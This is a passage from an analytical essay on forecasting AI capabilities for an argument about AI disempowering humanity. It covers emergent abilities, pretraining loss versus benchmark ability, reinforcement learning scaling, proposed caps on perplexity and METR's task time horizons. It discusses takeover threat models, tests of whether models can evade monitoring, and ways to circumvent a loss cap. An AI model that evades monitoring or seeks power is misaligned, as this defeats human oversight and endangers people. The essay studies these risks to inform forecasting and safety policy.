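Critics have also said that jumps appear only because graphs of emergence put computation or model size on a logarithmic axis, or because too few models exist between the small and the large ones. Wei answers in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic is still visible on a linear axis. He grants that the curve might be smooth if someone trained enough models in between. But developers increase model size by large factors. PaLM, for example, came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion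 parameters.

These gaps can make a smooth trend look sudden to users. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation halves the surprise per step, −ln p, and that each new generation of models uses 70 times as much computation as the last, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 roughly did. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes the fifty-step task 0.5% of the time. The next generation completes it 23% of the time, and the one after that 67%.

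The right measure to plot therefore depends on the question. The loss on each token may be better for understanding how networks learn, but anyone asking about disempowerment needs to know how likely a plan is to succeed, and by what date.

### Success at a whole plan

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. Success is all or nothing, like an exact-match score. A system that carried out 48 of the 50 necessary steps and then failed would not have taken control, though it might have done great damage. Even if each skill the plan needs improves smoothly, the chance that the whole plan works may stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

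Wei makes the same point with addition. If someone asks for 15 + 23, they want 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He thinks a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but says he has seen no substantial evidence that it can. Later forecasts of test scores provide some of that evidence, mostly for tests on which small models already had some success.

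Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, when they know which task to examine and how to break it down. Barak likewise argues that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. He concludes that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

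Even a good decomposition would leave a wide range. Suppose a forecaster knows that a plan has fifty independent steps and predicts that the next model's accuracy per step will be 0.97, give or take 0.02. This is an excellent forecast, but the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 8% to 61%. (Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can do better than the simple formula implies.)

The mirage result is therefore less reassuring than some people have taken it to be. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported Schaeffer's view that it could perhaps end the concern about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The result does support one kind of monitoring. If AI gets steadily better at the components of a dangerous plan, developers can measure that progress, and a test with enough trials will detect a success rate of 0.5%. But nobody can run a thousand trials of a plan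 to overpower governments, and developers can't tell from steady progress on the parts when the whole plan will work.

### From "unpredictable" to "likely soon"

If new AI abilities keep arriving by surprise, nobody can rule out that the ones needed to disempower humanity will come next. People sometimes cite this possibility as a reason to expect dangerous AI soon, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how probable it is.

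Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that some ability will appear within the next tenfold increase in computation. She tests today's models and finds that none does better than guessing. If she would be just as likely to see that result whether the ability was close or far away, Bayes' rule leaves her estimate at 10%.

Unpredictability does change the estimates of people who had relied on a trend. Suppose one forecaster extrapolates a curve and is 90% sure that the ability will arise within the next tenfold increase, while another extrapolates a different curve and is 99% sure that it won't. Both then learn that such curves can't be used to predict when abilities of this kind will arise. They now believe only that the ability requires between one and ten further tenfold increases, with each number equally likely. Both should now say 10%, which is 80 points below the first forecaster's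 original estimate and 9 points above the second's.

People who argue from "unpredictable" to "likely soon" consider only forecasters like the second one. Their argument is strong against those forecasters, since the history of Word in Context shows how wrong someone can be to treat failure at one scale as evidence that scale won't help. But the same uncertainty weakens the case of anyone who says that the ability will arrive by 2030 because the loss will have reached a certain value by then. OpenAI itself has said that it could not foresee which abilities would come at which loss.

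The 10% in this example comes from the assumption that the ability lies within ten tenfold increases in computation, not from unpredictability. At fivefold growth a year, developers would cover that whole range in about 14 years, so on this assumption the ability would arrive fairly soon. That conclusion depends on the growth in computation and on the belief that scale will be enough within that range. If the forecasters thought there was a 50% chance that scale alone would never produce the ability, their estimate for the next tenfold increase would be 5%.

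A better argument would use the record of past surprises as a base rate. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that even the largest models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. The share of those tasks that each later generation of models solved would be evidence about how often missing abilities arrive. It would be weaker evidence about strategy or persuasion, because test designers choose tasks they can score and that they expect models to manage eventually.

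Disempowerment also probably requires several abilities at once. If a plan needs four missing abilities and each has a 30% chance of appearing in the next generation, the chance of getting all four is under 1% if they arrive independently and 30% if they always arrive together. Models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated, which suggests that the true chance is well above 1%, but the experiments on random seeds show that particular skills can still fail to appear.

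### How much warning to expect

When abilities are hard to predict, the short warning can justify early precautions even if it gives no reason to raise the probability of harm. If people could see a 5% risk coming four years ahead, they might be able to wait before preparing safeguards, but with only three months' notice they would need to have safeguards ready already.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines how early a sudden ability can be predicted. The researchers took models that were still guessing on a test and fine-tuned them on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than usual, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to a handful of examples to estimate the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

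They fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. That margin is fairly wide, since by the corrected Chinchilla formula a model trained with 10^22 operations would need about eight times the computation to lower its loss by 0.1 nats. The comparison is rough because the training text differs, and many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1 nats.

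When Snell and colleagues left out the stronger of their small models, they could still predict the threshold across about a fourfold increase in computation on two tests and about a twofold increase on the other two. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase, but only for problems that smaller models sometimes solved. The table converts these increases into time, first using only the recent growth in training computation, then adding Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate of algorithmic progress.

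| Distance of the forecast, in computation | At fivefold growth a year | At twelvefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |

Even these figures assume that computation grows continuously. If each generation of models uses 70 times as much computation as the last, a method that can forecast only up to four times the current amount can't predict the next generation's abilities from the current one. It could provide a warning during the next generation's training run, when about a quarter of the run is complete.

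Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder programming test that Meta's Llama 2 models almost entirely failed. They predicted that the ability would appear in a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. Nobody has been able to check this prediction, because that would take a larger model trained on the same data. On the tests they could check, they were usually confident in their estimates but allowed some chance that the ability would appear considerably later.

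Fine-tuning also shows that the date an ability appears depends on the method used to elicit it. If a few hundred examples can bring it out in a weaker model, a developer who wants it can have it before prompting alone would produce it. A forecast based only on ordinary prompting may therefore predict too late a date.

Changes inside a model could also warn that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue repeated patterns. The predictions were based on when each model formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, which this ability requires. The models formed this head in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977), and the head typically gave about 15% of a training run's warning. So an ability that appears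 suddenly and depends on a new mechanism can still be predictable.

However, in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model could not learn the ability. Howe removed the false alarms by combining the signal with other parts of the mechanism, which was possible because researchers already understood how the ability works.

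Developers can't use either method on a whole plan for disempowerment, because nobody knows which internal mechanism to look for and there are no successful examples to fine-tune on. They can fine-tune models on components such as hacking, but success on those would not show how soon a system could carry out the whole plan.

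## Why models with the same loss can differ in ability

GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models released about a year apart, have nearly identical pretraining loss. On an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers usually report the loss of the base model, so nothing they do after pretraining changes the reported figure.

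In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of several generations of their models, so outsiders can now estimate how much AI progress the loss doesn't measure.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes many attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

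Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task and worse at prediction. Suppose a certain kind of problem has two possible approaches, only one of them works, and people who write about such problems choose it 10% of the time. A base model that predicts people perfectly gives the working approach a probability of 0.1, so it succeeds one time in ten. Reinforcement learning raises the probability to 0.8, so the model succeeds eight times in ten. But its average loss at the point where a human writer picks an approach rises from 0.33 to 1.47 nats, because its probabilities no longer match how often people choose each approach.

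Even a developer who measured the loss again after reinforcement learning would hardly notice a difference. If the solution is 1,000 tokens long and the choice of approach takes one token, the average loss per token rises by about 0.001 nats.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If the base model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success 96% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 6% of batches contain a success, and the rest give the algorithm nothing to reinforce. A better base model therefore makes more problems usable for training, though developers can also start with easier problems and move on to harder ones.

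### Longer reasoning

Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do by writing out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought). When developers measure loss, the model has to predict each token without first writing out any reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reports that base-model perplexity does track what models can do without written reasoning.

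The fifty-step task from the discussion of sudden abilities shows how much reasoning can add. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes it 8% of the time. Suppose the model checks each step, detects 80% of its mistakes, and redoes those steps once with the same 95% accuracy. Its first-try accuracy is still 95%, but the share of steps left wrong falls from 5% to 1.2%, and it completes the whole task 55% of the time.

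Repeated attempts can also help, if something can recognise a right answer. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95in 300. When this chance is plotted on a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by ten, the middle of the curve looks like steady improvement. In another essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that OpenAI's graphs for o1, its first large reasoning model, look the same. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since it would otherwise not have taken so long to develop, but he finds little evidence either way in the published data.

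### How predictable the returns are

Researchers have looked for scaling laws for reinforcement learning as well. The most thorough attempt is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on it. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

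R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the amount of computation that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase adds only about 3 percentage points.

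Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted how the run would continue, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many details of the recipe affected only how quickly the model approached the ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. A larger model also reached a higher ceiling.

Reinforcement learning is therefore fairly predictable once a run is under way, but forecasting it requires early results from the same run, with the same recipe and kind of problem. The held-out problems were mathematics problems like those in training, so the curve doesn't show how far the gains carry over to other work. Pretraining laws have been extended much further beyond the runs used to fit them.

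*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) is more pessimistic. From OpenAI's graphs for o1, Ord estimates that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation at the time of use, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny share of their training costs, but Ord argues that most of the room for such increases is gone. One reply is that developers can train the next model on good answers that took a lot of computation to produce, so that it may need less computation to produce similar ones. Progress on combined indexes has also continued through 2026 without an obvious slowdown, so if returns to reinforcement learning are falling, something else has made up for it.

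### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing loss with ability requires a measure of ability that stays useful for longer than any one test. Most tests are informative only briefly, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines tests of different difficulty into a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

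They give each model one number for its ability, θ, and each test one number for its difficulty, d, and another for its slope, a. In its simplest form, the model's expected score on the test is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. The models don't need to have taken the same tests. If one model took tests X and Y, and another took Y and Z, their scores on Y connect X and Z. Ho and colleagues used about 40 tests and 200 models.

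In scores published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini got 78% on a set of mock competition problems but only 19% on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark. The smaller GPT-5 nano got 8% on FrontierMath. The fit has to account for differences like these. The index gives GPT-5 mini 142.0 points and GPT-5 nano 138.8.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number oversimplifies ability and that developers can tune models for particular tests. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four test results. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune for tests more aggressively.

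The best score on the index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI reports that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch's earlier estimate, for reaching a given loss, was a threefold fall each year. The estimates use different methods and cover different periods, but one would expect a gap in this direction if many improvements raise ability without lowering the loss.

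### What OpenAI's losses show

Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's base models, measured on held-out code from the company itself. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

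According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. But Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, notes that Pachocki presents this range as an extrapolation and doesn't know which abilities would appear there. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the graph. Abilities were therefore matched to losses only after they appeared, which gives little help in predicting what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do.

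*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published series of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

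The earlier line, which shows loss falling by 0.022 a year, averages over two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. At the line's rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then hardly changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

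This makes a less dramatic explanation of the bend attractive. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary research to its new models and used computing capacity it couldn't exploit before. gw isn't certain of this, but treats it as the default unless another explanation proves better.

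The dates depend heavily on this choice. The table starts from a loss of 0.76 and shows how long it would take to reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The middle row treats the recent fall as catching up and uses the average rate of decline from GPT-3.5, at 0.99, to a loss of 0.76 about four years later.

| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
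| Cotra and Denain's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Average over the four years | 0.058 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Cotra and Denain's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

If the backlog explanation is right, the last row overstates the natural rate of progress, since a company can use up a backlog only once. The first row still wouldn't show that rate, because OpenAI's plateau seems to have been a failure to scale. Pachocki also thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them.

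### Whether the bend is a measurement artefact

Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how OpenAI took its measurements. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI admits that it has little of this held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96 even when the model predicts the text just as well. The figures could therefore hide part of any improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the flat period look flatter than it was, but it doesn't explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

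Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and other material, and found that the three losses closely tracked each other, so the concentration on code may not matter much. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Two companies with different data are unlikely to have made the same measurement error, so there probably was some acceleration. A sevenfold acceleration is much less certain, and that figure may reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties more than AI research in general.

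### Whether loss sets a minimum level of ability

Anthropic's figures come from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and the most important of them is visible in OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison:

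| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on an internal version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private tests to this version, so its results are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The public index still shows a similar pattern for o1 and o3, which score 142.7 and 147.1.

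Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. The table shows that it gives no upper bound, since o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss.

Under the lower bound, any model whose loss is no higher than GPT-4o's should score at least about 127. All the models in the table do, but OpenAI had put each of them through at least ordinary post-training. A raw base model with GPT-4.5's loss would do much worse on many tests, because it might respond to a question by writing more questions. The bound therefore describes what developers can get out of a base model with modest effort.

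*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, is not always more accurate. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by choosing the more probable answer. The first assigns the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it is always right, and its loss is 0.60 nats. The second assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 80% of questions and 0.45 on the rest. It is right only 80% of the time, but its average loss is 0.17 nats because it assigns the right answer such a high probability on most questions.

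A minimum for the average score also allows individual abilities to vary, as they did between the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on different text. Kaplan's "tends to" is fair for models from one company with similar training data, but applying it to a single ability, such as hacking, in a model from elsewhere would be risky.

Still, the disempowerment argument needs a lower bound, because it lets someone who expects the loss to fall also expect well-trained models to become at least somewhat more capable. How much more is uncertain, because the bound has been observed only at losses that models have already reached. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 nats lower. If that ratio held generally, matching o3's 22-point advantage through pretraining alone would require reducing the loss by about 0.06 nats, which would take 2.7 years at OpenAI's rate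 before 2026. OpenAI achieved that advantage in about one year by training the model to reason. Two models are far too few to establish a ratio, but the comparison shows roughly how much a forecast based only on loss would have missed.

### How much progress leaves the loss unchanged

A few pairs of models can't show how common such gains are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and Ivanov corrected for the different ways they split text into tokens. He then fitted a simple equation:

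ECI score = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the number of points that models gain each year when their base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at fixed perplexity improved about 52% as fast (35% to 75%). Perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

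If those rates held, developers who stopped lowering the loss would need about 1.9 years to make the progress that otherwise takes one year. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He is not sure that the result applies to the strongest closed models, or that it would hold if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve models.

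The second doubt is more serious. The equation adds the effects of loss and time, which assumes that post-training would have improved at the same rate with any base model. If reinforcement learning works better on better base models, some of the gains that the equation assigns to time depended on falling loss, and a cap could slow progress by more than half. But a cap would also push researchers and computation into post-training, which could then improve faster.

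The 6.9 points may also be too high as a measure of real ability. Open-weight developers seem to tune for tests more than others do, and such tuning would raise the index at a given loss. The effect attributed to release date also includes every other change, such as better training data. The result is a rough estimate of how much progress leaves loss unchanged, and it doesn't separate out the share that came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's headline figure stayed within the error bars when he varied the method, such as by using only one company's models.

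The pretraining scaling laws have an impressive record, but it covers only the improvement that comes through lower loss. If roughly half of recent progress came from elsewhere, as the estimate suggests, a forecast of ability needs a separate reason to expect that half to continue. Khatri's curves help somewhat within a training run, but nobody has a comparable law for the invention of new post-training methods.

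### Why the index did not accelerate in 2026

If lower loss brings more ability, the ECI should have risen faster once OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast. METR found no matching change in the ECI or in its own index, the METR Capability Index. Ho and colleagues had reported that their method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months in simulated data. By December 2026, ten months had passed since the loss began falling faster.

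Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll summarises the note, and that getting better at this can raise test scores even when the loss barely changes. The balance between the two sources of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The indexes capture both sources because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

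Suppose an index rises 14 points every year. Before 2026, lower loss contributes 1 of those points and better use of reasoning contributes 13. From 2026 on, each contributes 7. The contribution of lower loss has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises at the same rate.

This explanation also fits the opposite case in 2024, when the index accelerated as OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while its loss stayed nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas many people attribute its acceleration to coding agents that speed up AI research.

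METR's explanation requires a coincidence, because progress in using output tokens must have slowed by about as much as the contribution from loss grew. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computation from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it did. Alternatively, the acceleration in loss may be smaller than it looks, or a nat of improvement on OpenAI's code may matter less for the tests in the index than people assume. Scores on tests where models have to answer without written reasoning could help decide, because they should show a break in 2026 if METR is right.

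### Why a cap on loss would not cap ability

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He grants that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and has an unknown minimum.

In 2025, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, as Faisal notes, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push companies to train smaller base models and use more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. He would instead combine several measures, including an index of ability after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

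In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but describe several ways around it. Their simplest example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, although it could still do almost any job. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then quickly make up the lost progress once someone lifted or broke the limit.

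Most importantly for disempowerment, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. If so, the loss could stop falling entirely without ruling out the abilities in Dung's capability premise. This weakens the sceptical argument that dangerous AI must be far away because pretraining has slowed. The same argument would have badly underestimated progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

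The same evidence weakens the case for using forecasts of loss to predict danger. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in areas where a program can easily check the result, such as mathematics and code. Many of the abilities that would help an AI gain power, such as judging how a government will respond to a threat, can't be checked this way, and an attempt can take months to succeed or fail.

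## From single answers to long tasks

The third link of the inference assumes that models that do well at short tasks, such as exam questions, will come to do well at long ones too. The systems that worry Carlsmith make a plan, carry it out over weeks or months, and change it when something goes wrong. The best evidence comes from METR, which measures how long a task an AI can finish and doesn't use the AI's prediction loss.

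### What an agent does between answers

Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to edit a file. Scaffolding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next action. An agent looking for the cause of a crash may repeat this loop hundreds of times. It has to keep track of its goal, learn from each failed test, and go back when an earlier step turns out to be wrong.

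A task doesn't count as long in this sense just because it takes many hours in total. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

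Agents used to be bad at this in a very visible way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and found that 12 of them failed because the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked. For o1 this explained only 2 of 32 failures. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. (It was also failing at harder tasks, since it could do more of the easy ones.)

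*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a model prompted to reconsider its answers may spoil correct ones. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right, then reviews them all. If it fixes half of its mistakes but wrongly changes 3% of the correct steps, its error rate rises from 5% to about 5.4%. Outside feedback, such as a program that crashes or a test that passes, is more useful because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

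### Timing tasks on people

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest takes about three seconds and asks which of four files is a shell script. Another takes nine minutes and involves fixing the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
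2. Pay skilled people to attempt them. The typical participant had about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks nobody had a usable time, so the researchers estimated one.
3. Let an AI agent attempt each task about eight times, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success as a function of the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

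The curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the agent succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an employee's work, because the people METR paid were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, so a task at the edge of a two-hour horizon might take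 a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

### The trend and the top of the scale

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Recent models were already improving faster than that, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, but they showed a steeper recent trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

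Models' time horizons then began to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take this number literally, because the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

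The trend is well measured up to about a working day or two, and after that it is mostly guesswork. Two reanalyses have checked the measured part. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would shift forecast dates by only about eight months at the slower rate. One possible bias remains untested. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

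The second check tests METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and uses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty grows with length. Difficulty hardly grows between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress models made through the 2-to-30-minute range was easier than it looked. But this can't explain the speed-up since 2025, because the leading models had already passed that range, and beyond it each doubling again adds about the same amount of difficulty.

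### From 50% to 99%

Few people would give an important job to a worker who fails half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. A simple model can provide an estimate instead.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes counted in human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

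probability of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is what one would expect if a long task is a chain of small ones and failure at any of them is fatal. To find the 99% horizon, set the left side to 0.99 and solve for t. The result is t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 × T₅₀, or about one 69th of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. For 99.9% the length is about one minute.

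Ord's constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports more recent horizons for one of the same AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 2.75. The predicted ratio of about 3 lies between these findings, so Ord's model is a decent summary near the middle of the curve. Further out, the choice of curve matters a good deal. The table takes a 50% horizon of 12 hours and compares Ord's model with METR's S-shaped curve, fitted to two different ratios between the 50% and 80% horizons.

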